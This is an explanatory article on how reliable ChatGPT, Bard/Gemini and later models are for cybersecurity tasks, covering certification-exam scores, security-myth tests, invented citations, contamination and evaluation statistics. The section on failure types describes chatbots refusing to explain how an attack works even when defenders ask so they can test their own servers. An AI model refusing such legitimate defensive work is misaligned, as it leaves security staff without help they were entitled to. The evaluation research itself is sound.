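# Are Large Language Models Such as ChatGPT and Google Bard Reliable for Cyber-Defence Work? The Evaluations and What They Show

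## What defenders ask of a chatbot and how its answers are scored

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that generate written answers to prompts. The best-known products built on them are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini. People who defend computer networks use these general-purpose chatbots to look up unfamiliar attacks, summarize long reports, judge how urgent a flaw is and draft fixes. Because a mistake can leave a network open to intruders, researchers have since 2023 tested the models on security tasks with known answers and recorded how often and in what ways they went wrong.

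### The jobs that follow one new vulnerability

Suppose the maker of a hospital's file-transfer software announces a vulnerability that lets anyone who can reach the server over the internet run commands on it. The vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public list of known flaws. The hospital's two security staff haven't met this kind of flaw before, so they ask a chatbot what an attacker can do with it and whether the firewall helps. They also need to know how serious it is, because forty other patches are waiting. The usual measure is CVSS, a standard formula that turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. A chatbot can read the announcement and propose a score.

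*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) describes the typical request. An analyst pastes in a threat report, a written account of an attack campaign, and asks for the name of the attacking group, the campaign's start date, the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities exploited and the attack vector, meaning the way in. These four facts then go into a structured format such as STIX, which other security software can read. Such information is called cyber threat intelligence, and the more capable and patient groups are called advanced persistent threats, or APTs. Analysts might also ask the chatbot about a group without giving it a report. The paper treats this as a separate task, information generation, because the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

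Alerts arrive on Wednesday. These are automatic messages that something on the network looks suspicious, and most have an innocent cause. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, has to sort them and follow the worrying ones through the logs until it knows what happened. The security flaw still needs a fix. If the vendor has none ready, or if the hospital wrote part of the software itself, somebody must find the faulty code and rewrite it to block the attack without breaking the program.

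These jobs depend on one another. If the chatbot picks the wrong CVE number out of Tuesday's report, the staff may patch the wrong program and search the logs for the wrong traces. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey the field with this dependence in mind, treating attack and defence as one lifecycle and asking what language models contribute at each stage. An evaluation that tests one job at a time is easier to score, but it misses the errors that one job causes in another.

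### The products behind the names

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company built it by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which means training an already trained model further for a particular use. Human trainers ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to guide this further training. OpenAI warned at the time that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It said one cause was that this stage of training has no source of truth to check replies against.

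A 2023 result for "Bard" can concern any of three models, depending on the month. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, running on a model called LaMDA, and switched it to PaLM 2 in May. On 6 December 2023 Google moved the English version to a tuned form of Gemini Pro, as Hsiao (2023) announced in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*. Google then renamed Bard after Gemini, its most capable family of models, according to its post *Bard becomes Gemini*. AARP's *In the AI Arms Race, Google Bard Morphs Into Gemini* dates the change to around 8 February 2024.

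In December 2026 each name covers several models. ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers get a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in the Chat tab, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026), while a separate Work tab handles tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the larger Astra as the model for the hardest projects. Users of the free and Go plans have had GPT-6 Luna since October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives OpenAI's count of more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans can use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced the same month in *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

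Researchers often query a model through its API, the programming interface, rather than through the chat product. The chat product may add web search, hidden instructions or a memory of earlier conversations, so its answers can differ from the API's. An API score is therefore evidence about the model, but only indirect evidence of what the hospital's staff will see in their browser.

### How an evaluation produces a score

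Most evaluations go through the same seven steps. Tuesday's job, pulling four facts out of a threat report, can illustrate them.

1. Choose the tasks. The researchers decide what the model must do and on what material, say 200 published threat reports. A paragraph that names one group is a much easier test than a full report that names six, so this choice already limits what the final number can mean.
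2. Fix the gold labels, the answers that will count as correct. Experts read each report and write the four facts down, or the researchers take them from an existing database. Some labels are open to dispute. Mezzi and colleagues print an excerpt about the group APT37 that, out of context, supports two readings of the way in: a spear-phishing link (a link in a deceptive message aimed at a chosen victim) or an unknown vector.
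3. Write the prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions only; a few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples. Mezzi and colleagues also give the model a role, break the job into steps, prescribe an output format and supply a closed list of permitted attack vectors. The solved examples have to come from reports outside the test set, or the score will partly measure copying.
4. Query the model. An LLM writes its reply piece by piece, and usually a weighted random draw picks each piece, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Careful researchers record the exact version and settings, and ask more than once.
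5. Extract the answers. The reply may be a chatty paragraph, and a script or a person has to turn it into four fields. If the script looks for the CVE number in one place and the model has put it in another, a correct answer counts as missing.
6. Score the answers against the gold labels. Somebody has to decide whether "ScarCruft", another name for APT37, is a match, and whether the right year with the wrong month earns anything.
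7. Compare models on the same items. Small gaps mean little when the test is short: for a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 72 to 88.

What the model has to produce varies more than the steps do. Four designs cover most of the literature.

Exam questions are multiple-choice, so scoring the model's answers takes no judgement, and testing it on thousands of questions costs little. But random guessing earns 25% on average when there are four options, and the hospital's problems do not come with options. Well-known exam questions may also be in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

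In an expert-graded test, researchers question the chatbot much as security staff would, and specialists mark its free-text replies for correctness and completeness. This is close to how people use a chatbot, but the method is slow, so the tests tend to be short, and the marks depend on who gives them. The results are much easier to trust when two graders work separately and the study reports how often they agreed.

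The seven steps above describe extraction scored against labelled documents. This design scales well and distinguishes facts the model missed from facts it wrongly added. However, labelling the documents takes expert hours, and the score doesn't measure whether the extracted facts would have helped anyone.

An agent uses a model to work in steps with tools, such as searching logs or running code, instead of giving one answer, so it needs a different kind of test. Researchers build an imitation of the hospital's network, plant an attack in its logs, let the agent investigate, and check whether it found the point of entry. This design resembles the SOC's work more closely than any other, but it is harder to tell what caused a result. Xu and colleagues point out that the model is a core component of an agent but only one part of it, and that a model's faults can grow once the agent acts on them.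 A poor result may come from the model, the search tool or the instructions that connect them, and a good result in a small, tidy network may not carry over to a large, noisy one.

### Ten alerts

Whichever design the researchers choose, "reliable" covers four properties, and a model can do well on some and badly on others. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Consistency is whether it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. The harm from its errors depends on which mistakes it makes and what they lead to. An invented example of ten alerts from the hospital's Wednesday, four of them real attacks, can illustrate all four properties.

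| Alert | Truth | Model's verdict | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | attack | attack | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | attack | attack | 0.70 | yes |
| 4 | attack | harmless | 0.90 | no |
| 5 | harmless | attack | 0.95 | no |
| 6 | harmless | attack | 0.60 | no |
| 7 | harmless | harmless | 0.95 | yes |
| 8 | harmless | harmless | 0.85 | yes |
| 9 | harmless | harmless | 0.70 | yes |
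| 10 | harmless | harmless | 0.60 | yes |

Seven verdicts out of ten are correct, so plain accuracy is 70%. That figure mixes two very different mistakes. Alerts 5 and 6 are false positives (FP), harmless events that the model labelled as attacks. Alert 4 is a false negative (FN), a real attack that it labelled harmless. Alerts 1, 2 and 3 are true positives (TP), attacks that it caught. Precision is the share of reported attacks that are real, and recall is the share of real attacks that the model reported:

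Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A model that reported only alert 1 would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, while F1 is 0.40. The same formulas apply to Tuesday's report, with CVE numbers or group names in place of alerts.

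If the staff run the ten alerts through the model again, it might catch alert 4 and miss alert 1, with its other verdicts unchanged. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 would all stay the same, even though the model had changed its verdict on two of the four real attacks. The staff can detect this only by repeating the test. A simple measure of consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same, here 8 out of 10. Mezzi and colleagues instead draw many random samples from the observed results, compute the mean of each, and report the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those means. A wide range means that a single run is a poor predictor of the next.

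Calibration concerns the confidence column. A researcher can ask the model to state a confidence, or can compute one from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, as Mezzi and colleagues do. In a perfectly calibrated model, 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.90 are correct, 60% of those with 0.60, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

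ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Two bins are enough for ten alerts. Six verdicts have a confidence of 0.80 or more (alerts 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8). Their average confidence is 0.917 and their accuracy is 4/6, or 0.667, a gap of 0.25. The other four have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.10. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19, where zero would be perfect. The model is overconfident in the high-confidence bin and slightly underconfident in the other, which the single figure of 0.19 doesn't show. ECE also depends on how the alerts are binned. With all ten in one bin, the opposite errors partly cancel and ECE falls to 0.11.

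Mezzi and colleagues also report the Brier score, which, unlike ECE, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score here is 0.245. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.50 would score 0.25, so these confidence figures are barely more useful than giving 0.50 every time.

Poor calibration causes harm when software acts on confidence without a human check. If the hospital let a program close or escalate every alert with a confidence of at least 0.90, the program would act on five verdicts. Two would be wrong, including the one that missed the attack. Underconfidence is also harmful. Mezzi and colleagues note that a program that discards low-confidence findings may throw away a correct CVE number, leaving the vulnerability unrepaired.

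None of these measures accounts for the time lost to a mistake. F1 weighs a false positive and a false negative equally, but the hospital would not. If a false alarm takes one hour of an analyst's time and a missed attack takes 500 hours to clean up, the model's errors on the ten alerts take 502 hours. A rule that labels every alert an attack has a worse F1, 0.57, but its errors take only 6 hours. The hours assigned to each error are invented, but any realistic gap between them can reorder a ranking of models.

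### When real attacks are rare

Real attacks make up a far smaller share of alerts in a working SOC than the four in ten used in the worked example. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day and one in a hundred is real, a model that correctly classifies 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless events will catch 95 of the 100 attacks. It will also raise false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 harmless events, or 495 of them. The analysts will then receive 590 supposed attacks, of which 95 are real, a precision of 16%, and about five in six of their investigations will find no attack.

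The general formula, with the base rate standing for the share of alerts that are real, is:

Precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For half of the reported attacks to be real at this base rate and recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 1%. The model from the ten alerts had a false-positive rate of 2 in 6 and a recall of 0.75. With one real attack in a hundred, the same model's precision would fall from 60% to about 2%. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore does not carry over to a live network unless it is corrected for the base rate.

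Accuracy is even less informative when attacks are rare. A program that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate on these 10,000 alerts but catches no attacks. A model that misses all 100 attacks and raises 400 false alarms is still 95% accurate, because it makes 500 errors in 10,000. The model with 95% accuracy on both kinds of alert is far better, and some teams would gladly review 590 alerts instead of 10,000. They would have to accept that five real attacks a day are among the 9,410 alerts that nobody opens.

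### Hallucination, error, misreading and refusal

A count of mistakes also leaves out their kind, which determines how easily a defender can catch them. The most publicized kind is hallucination, which is output with no support in the input or in fact, such as an invented source, CVE number or software package. For example, staff might ask which vulnerability the group in Tuesday's report exploited, and the model might reply with a CVE number that appears nowhere in the report and has no connection with the group. Looking the number up in the public list will often expose the error, but finding an entry does not prove the answer right. CVE numbers consist of a year and a serial number, so an invented one may belong to a real flaw in an unrelated product.

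In an ordinary wrong answer, the model makes a bad judgement but invents nothing. For example, it may rate Monday's vulnerability as moderate when it is critical. The vulnerability and the rating scale both exist, so the staff can find the error only by redoing the judgement or asking someone who can.

A chatbot can also misread context. This is easy to do with threat reports because, as Mezzi and colleagues explain, a report on one campaign often mentions other groups that used the same methods, or other methods that the same group used elsewhere. If a model returns a CVE number from such a background paragraph, the number is real and appears in both the report and the public list, so searching for it won't reveal the mistake. A person has to read the passage to catch it, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

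A refusal is the easiest failure to notice. Defenders might ask how an attack works so that they can test their own server, and the chatbot may decline because the same explanation would help an attacker. The refusal doesn't mislead them, but it leaves the job undone, and researchers differ in how they score it. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 72% when refusals count as errors and 90% when researchers leave them out.

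## A certification exam taken by ChatGPT and Bard

Existing exams are a ready source of security questions with known answers. In a study published in *Computers & Security* in 2024, Raman, Calyam and Achuthan used the Certified Ethical Hacker exam to compare ChatGPT with Bard. The company EC-Council offers this multiple-choice test to people who, with permission, attack systems to find flaws before criminals do. According to GovTech's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Pass Ethical Hacking Exams*, the study was a collaboration between the University of Missouri and Amrita University in India, and it ended in November 2023.

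The researchers put questions from the exam to both chatbots. One was about the man-in-the-middle attack, in which a third party intercepts communication between two systems. Both chatbots explained the attack and suggested protections. After a wrong answer, the researchers asked "are you sure?" and recorded the reply. They also had the chatbots explain every response. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80.8% and Bard's was 82.6%. The study also measured comprehensiveness, clarity and conciseness. GovTech reports that both chatbots did well on all three but gives no scores. Calyam thought the chatbots were useful for a first look at a problem before calling an expert. He also warned that a company might act on a wrong answer and believe it had fixed a vulnerability that was still there.

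GovTech gives neither the number of questions nor the model versions. Based on the end date, Bard was probably running on PaLM 2. The ChatGPT version is less certain, because OpenAI then offered GPT-3.5 free and GPT-4 to subscribers. Their scores can differ considerably. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) estimated that GPT-4 would have earned about 17% more points than GPT-3.5 on a university algorithms exam.

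### The "are you sure?" prompt

Challenging a chatbot only when its answer is wrong gives it a hint that an analyst at work couldn't give, because the analyst doesn't know which answers are wrong. These challenges can raise a score but never lower it. With four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time, so guessing this way would raise an initial score of 75% to about 83%. GovTech calls the two scores "cumulative" accuracy, which suggests that they include correct second answers, though the article doesn't state this explicitly.

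Other researchers challenged every answer, as a real user would have to. *Comparative performance of artificial ıntelligence models in physical medicine and rehabilitation* tested three models on 94 medical board questions. Asking "Are you sure?" cut ChatGPT-3.5's correct answers from 60 to 46, GPT-4's from 70 to 62 and Bard's from 62 to 61. Each model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Raman, Venugopalan and Kamal (2024), in *Evaluating HRM literacy*, put 134 human-resources questions to ChatGPT and Bard and found that asking them to confirm their answers improved neither. If the hospital's chatbot changes its answer when challenged, the staff have no good reason to prefer the new one.

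### How much a gap of 1.8 points means

Bard's lead over ChatGPT could be real or luck, and which is more plausible depends on the number of questions. If both chatbots answered the same questions and each answer was marked simply right or wrong, the test had at least 167 questions, the smallest number that yields 80.8% and 82.6% after rounding. On a test of that size, ChatGPT would have answered 135 questions correctly and Bard 138, a difference of three.

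If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples of n questions each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.808, p₂ = 0.826 and n = 167, the margin of error is 8.3 points, so Bard's true lead could be as large as 10 points, or Bard could trail by more than 6. The margin would be 4.8 points with 500 questions and 3.4 with 1,000, still too large for a 1.8-point gap to show which chatbot is better.

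To work out how many questions are enough, researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, four out of five studies would detect it at the 5% significance level. In the formula below, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.155 + 0.144) / 0.018² ≈ 7,200 questions per chatbot

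The gap enters as a square, so a gap half as large would take about four times as many questions.

Giving both chatbots the same questions reduces the number needed to compare them. Only questions that exactly one chatbot gets right help show which is better. If these make up 10% of the test, about 2,400 questions are enough to tell the two apart; at 20%, it takes about 4,800. On the 167-question test, a 10% rate means about 17 such questions, with Bard right on ten and ChatGPT on seven. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 63% of the time.

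Results from other professions support the same conclusion. On the 134 human-resources questions, ChatGPT led by 84.3% to 82.8%, a difference of two answers. Raman, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-driven education*, found ChatGPT significantly more accurate than Bard on 150 supply-chain questions. On the 103 radiology questions in *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination*, ChatGPT scored 40.8%, Bard 38.8% and GPT-4 65.0%. The p-value for the gap between ChatGPT and Bard was 0.86, so two equally good models would very often produce a gap that large. The choice of ChatGPT version made about twelve times as much difference there as the choice between ChatGPT and Bard. The ethical-hacking scores therefore give the hospital no reason to pick one product over the other.

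### Passing an exam and doing the work

The finding that both chatbots got roughly four in five questions right is better supported than their ranking. But lucky guesses can raise a multiple-choice score. If every question had four options and ChatGPT guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it would need to know only 74.4% of the answers to score 80.8%.

An exam question also includes every fact needed to answer it. When the hospital's staff ask whether their firewall blocks Monday's attack, the right reply may be to ask which software version they run, but an exam gives no marks for asking. The exam also counts a wrong definition the same as a wrong claim that a patch has fixed a vulnerability. The score doesn't measure consistency or calibration unless someone repeats the questions and records the model's confidence.

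*Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (Tann, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of skill in the same year as the ethical-hacking study. In a capture-the-flag challenge, participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers tried seven such tasks with ChatGPT, Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, feeding in results and asking for next steps. ChatGPT solved six, Bard two and Bing one, although Bing came close on several others. The gap between ChatGPT and Bard was much wider than on the exam, but it rests on only seven tasks. ChatGPT solved both of the tasks Bard solved and four more. If the two chatbots were equally able, four disagreements would all favour the same one by chance one time in eight.

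Tann and colleagues tested only ChatGPT on the certification questions, in July 2023. They gave it 238 questions for five certifications from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Two experts independently sorted the questions into factual ones, which ask for a stated fact, and conceptual ones, which require working something out, such as the smallest address range that covers four networks. On the entry-level exam, ChatGPT got 82% of the factual single-answer questions right and 53% of the conceptual ones. On questions that could have several correct options, it got 50% of the factual ones and 33% of the conceptual ones right. Over all five exams, it answered 146 questions correctly, or 61%. It scored higher on the expert exam (73%) than on the entry-level one (62%), so an exam's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

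### Exam questions in the training data

The Cisco questions came from ExamTopics, a public website that collects exam questions. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers from pages like these end up in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A candidate posts a remembered question, other visitors debate the answer, a program copies the page along with millions of others, and the model learns the question and answer together.

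In a hypothetical 100-question exam, a model that saw 40 of the questions in training might get 39 of those right, along with 42 of the 60 new ones. It would score 81%, but its accuracy on the new questions would be 70%. The lower figure is more relevant to the hospital because its problems are also new.

Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly, because developers rarely disclose their training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, Keppler, Kunz and colleagues looked for indirect signs by comparing scores on two sets of questions. One was a widely copied set of 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, a general benchmark, and the other was a less familiar set of Cisco questions. Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2 and Phi-3 did suspiciously well on the MMLU set, which suggests that their training had fitted them to it, though the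 two sets also differ in content. The researchers also shuffled the answer options to see whether scores held steady. This can expose a model that has memorised the letter of the correct answer, but not one that has memorised its wording.

Writing a new exam reduces the risk that a model has already seen the material, but doesn't eliminate it. Bordt and von Luxburg copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam sheet by hand, and graders marked it blind alongside the exams of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 points out of 40. The researchers declined to conclude that it understood computer science, because their questions resembled exams and solved homework available online.

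Exams are still quick to mark, and because people take the same tests, a model's score can be compared with a human pass mark. The largest certification test described below covers 45 models and 437 questions, or nearly 20,000 answers. If these were free-text answers that took two minutes each to grade, a specialist would need about 655 hours. Exams are therefore a sensible first filter, especially for finding topics on which a model does poorly. However, the pass mark is only a minimum, and a human candidate who reaches it may also have years of practice that a model with the same score lacks.

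### Certification scores in 2026

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) builds that larger test from four sets of certification questions. The Cisco set covers general networking and security. Two sets come from Fortinet, which sells firewalls and other security products. One of these, the NSE set, covers how to configure Fortinet's own products, and the other covers the basic concepts of industrial control systems. The fourth set covers ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants.

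Each model saw five solved examples before every question and had to choose all the correct options and no others; half-right answers earned nothing. The researchers took 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, as the human standard. A selection of their results, in percent, shows how much the subject matters:

| Model | Cisco (200 questions) | Industrial concepts (43) | ISA/IEC 62443 (53) | Fortinet products (141) |
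|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 86.0 | 73.6 | 61.7 |

Strong models now pass the Cisco questions comfortably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, does not. It scored 67%, near the 61% that Tann and colleagues measured on other Cisco questions in 2023. OpenAI's models have hardly improved on questions about Fortinet's products. GPT-5 answered 75 of the 141 questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 73. No model got more than 88 right, far below the 113 needed for 80%.

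The industrial-standard results are less certain because the set has only 53 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model to pass, got 43 right and would have failed with one more mistake. The 95% interval for its score is about 69% to 89%.

The questions that models still get wrong are about exact details. For Fortinet, these include which routing rule takes precedence when several apply, what the default settings are, and how features of different products interact. For the industrial standard, models had trouble saying which activities belong to the "assess" phase of its security lifecycle. So when the hospital asks about its firewall, a model may explain firewalls in general very well but still be wrong about how that particular product handles the traffic.

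Keppler and colleagues think the likely cause is that web text contains plenty of general security knowledge but little proprietary documentation and few formal standards. They also had GPT-5 describe what makes questions hard, then tested whether a model could use the descriptions to sort unseen questions into easy, medium and hard. The average F1 was 39.0%, against 33.3% for random guessing, so the descriptions capture only a little of the difficulty. The marking rule may also explain part of the Fortinet result, since many of the hardest Fortinet questions have several correct options.

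The questions come from ExamTopics and similar sites, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have inflated these scores. But the models did badly on questions about Fortinet's products, which came from the same kind of site, so having the questions online is not enough to produce a high score. Visitors to such sites also tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising, which may make the sets harder than the real exams and lower the scores. The researchers reviewed every question and answer key by hand, but some wrong labels may remain.

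A separate check shows that some of the questions are very easy. Keppler and colleagues removed every question that at least two of three very small models could answer, which eliminated 109 of the 200 Cisco questions and 55 of the 141 in the Fortinet product set.

The newest models in the table date from 2025, and ChatGPT and Gemini now use newer ones. The models also had to answer from memory. A chatbot with web search or a copy of the firewall's manual could look up many of the product details that these models got wrong. Its answer would then depend on finding the right page and reading it correctly, which a certification exam doesn't test.

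## ChatGPT and Bard on common security myths

Most of the hospital's employees will never take a certification exam, but they may well ask a chatbot about a security claim they have heard. A nurse who works from home might ask whether a VPN, a service that encrypts a device's internet traffic, keeps hackers out of her laptop. It doesn't, and if the chatbot says it does, she may stop taking other precautions without the security staff knowing.

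Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, tested ChatGPT and Bard on 122 security and privacy myths. They found the myths by searching about 400 academic papers on what the public believes about technology. The myths concern blockchains (25), privacy tools (25), malware (21), the web (20), connected devices (17) and law (14). A typical one is that websites are trustworthy if they use HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock, when in fact a fraudster's website can use HTTPS too.

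The researchers put each claim into the same short prompt, which said that the user had heard it and asked whether it was true. They then gave every reply one of five labels:

- Negate: the reply points out that the claim is false.
- Support: the reply confirms the claim.
- Partially support: the reply confirms the claim to a limited degree and doesn't mention what is wrong with it.
- Noncommittal: the reply takes no definite position.
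- Unrelated: the reply doesn't address the claim.

Only "negate" counted as correct, and only "support" counted as an error. Two of the researchers wrote a labelling guide from 60 replies, tried it on 100 more, and then labelled the rest separately, meeting at intervals to settle differences. Before each discussion, their agreement was at least 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

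κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With only two labels, one of them covering 70% of replies, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time. A kappa of 0.80 would then mean they agreed on about 92% of replies.

### One query, five repeats and five wordings

In the first experiment, the researchers asked about each claim once. In the second, they asked four more times in the same words. In the third, they used software to reword each claim, picked four good paraphrases by hand, and combined the replies with the one from the first experiment. The results, in percent of the 122 claims, were:

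| Experiment | Chatbot | Correct | Error | Neither | More than one stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | ChatGPT | 70.5 | 16.4 | 13.1 | – |
| One query | Bard | 72.1 | 26.2 | 1.7 | – |
| Same wording, five replies | ChatGPT | 58.2 | 27.0 | 14.8 | 29.5 |
| Same wording, five replies | Bard | 63.9 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| Five wordings | ChatGPT | 45.9 | 33.6 | 20.5 | 45.1 |
| Five wordings | Bard | 47.5 | 39.3 | 13.2 | 44.3 |

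When queried once about each of 122 common security myths, Bard endorsed 32 and ChatGPT endorsed 20, an average error rate of 21.3%. ChatGPT took no position on another 12. One chatbot said it was "true that malware is most commonly downloaded through" file-sharing sites.

Across the second and third experiments, the error rate averaged 32.6%. Much of the increase comes from the scoring. The researchers collected five replies per claim and counted an error if any reply supported the claim, and a correct result only if all five denied it. In one example from Chen and colleagues' conference slides, the claim that VPNs keep hackers out of a device drew three denials and two endorsements, so it counted as an error. Under this rule, extra queries can raise the error rate but never lower it. A chatbot with a 10% chance of endorsing a claim each time will endorse it at least once in five tries 41%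 of the time. The higher rate includes claims that the chatbots endorse only some of the time, so someone who asks once still faces roughly the single-query error rate.

Both experiments used five replies per claim, which makes repeating and rewording easier to compare. Rewording claims instead of repeating them raised the average error rate from 28.7% to 36.5% and doubled the share of claims on which a chatbot took at least two different stances, from 22.1% to 44.7%. The paraphrases were often very close to the original. For example, "If I do not open an infected file, it can't do any harm" became "A malicious file cannot cause me harm if I don't open it." Two people with the same worry could therefore get opposite advice because they phrased it differently.

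The chatbots did worst on law, with error rates above 40% in every experiment except Bard on a single query, where the rate was about 25%. These figures are rough because there were only 14 legal claims. ChatGPT's 42.9% on a single query is six errors, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 67%. Some of the errors also depend on a single word. One claim was that consent to process personal data must be "explicit" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is false in general, because ordinary consent only has to be unambiguous. But a hospital that relies on consent to process health data does need explicit consent, so a chatbot that endorsed the claim would have been right in that case.

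Malware is closer to what the security staff worry about. ChatGPT endorsed one of the 21 claims about malware when queried once, and five over repeated queries.

A few replies that counted as correct could still mislead a hurried reader who stopped after the first sentence. In the repeated-query experiment, about 3% of ChatGPT's replies and 1% of Bard's first agreed with the claim and then contradicted it. When asked whether people have an absolute right to be forgotten under the GDPR, ChatGPT began with "Yes, it is true" and only later explained that the right has exceptions.

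### A test with only false claims

A program that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100% on this test. But wrongly denying good advice is also harmful, and the test couldn't detect that kind of error, such as a chatbot telling the nurse that two-factor authentication doesn't make her account harder to steal. Adding 122 true claims would have cut the always-no program's score to 50%. The prompt may also have encouraged denials, since people often say "I've heard" about things they doubt.

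The choice of claims could have raised or lowered the scores. The chatbots' training data probably included many of the myths, both from people who believed them and from people correcting them. Chen and colleagues expected the chatbots to do worse on misconceptions that nobody had studied publicly.

The comparison between the two products is weak because the researchers queried ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its API but queried Bard through its web page. Bard's single-query error rate was 9.8 percentage points higher, but the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points if we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples.

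Chen and colleagues reported collecting the replies on 14 and 15 March 2023, before Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. The published conference version gives the same dates. Until the public release, only "trusted testers" could use Bard, according to Fox Business' *Google opens access to ChatGPT rival Bard*. The researchers may have had early access, or the dates may be wrong. They described Bard as running on LaMDA, which fits any date before May. In either case, the scores are for one of the earliest versions of Bard.

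### Invented sources before and after web search

In the fourth experiment, after the repeated queries, the researchers asked each chatbot for the sources of its answers. ChatGPT supplied 946 web addresses. Bard refused every request, so they used the 66 addresses it had displayed unprompted under some replies. They counted an address as invalid if it returned an error and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. 67.7% of ChatGPT's addresses and 21.2% of Bard's were invalid.

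Bard could search the web and ChatGPT's API version couldn't, which probably explains most of the gap. Without search, a model can produce a plausible web address from patterns in its training text, even if the page doesn't exist. An archive can miss real pages, so a few of the "invalid" addresses may once have worked.

Of ChatGPT's valid addresses, 81.7% led to a page on the right subject, compared with 55.8% of Bard's. Overall, about 26% of all the addresses ChatGPT gave and 44% of Bard's were both valid and relevant.

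The researchers also read pages that the chatbots had cited for wrong answers. About 10% of these pages contained false information, and about 25% contained the correct answer. For example, ChatGPT agreed that bookmarks saved in a browser's private mode disappear afterwards, and cited a Mozilla help page that says they are kept.

Search has made invented addresses much rarer since then. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran nearly the same check on ten models and agents with web search, and found that between 3% and 13% of their addresses were dead and had no archived copy. The comparison with the earlier 67.7% is inexact because the questions were different and the 2026 study excluded pages that block automated visitors, but the drop is too large for these differences to explain.

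A low rate can still mean many bad addresses in a long report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent, which searches in many steps and writes up the results, cited an average of 113 addresses per question, of which 13.3%, or about 15, were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, of which about 1.4 were apparently invented.

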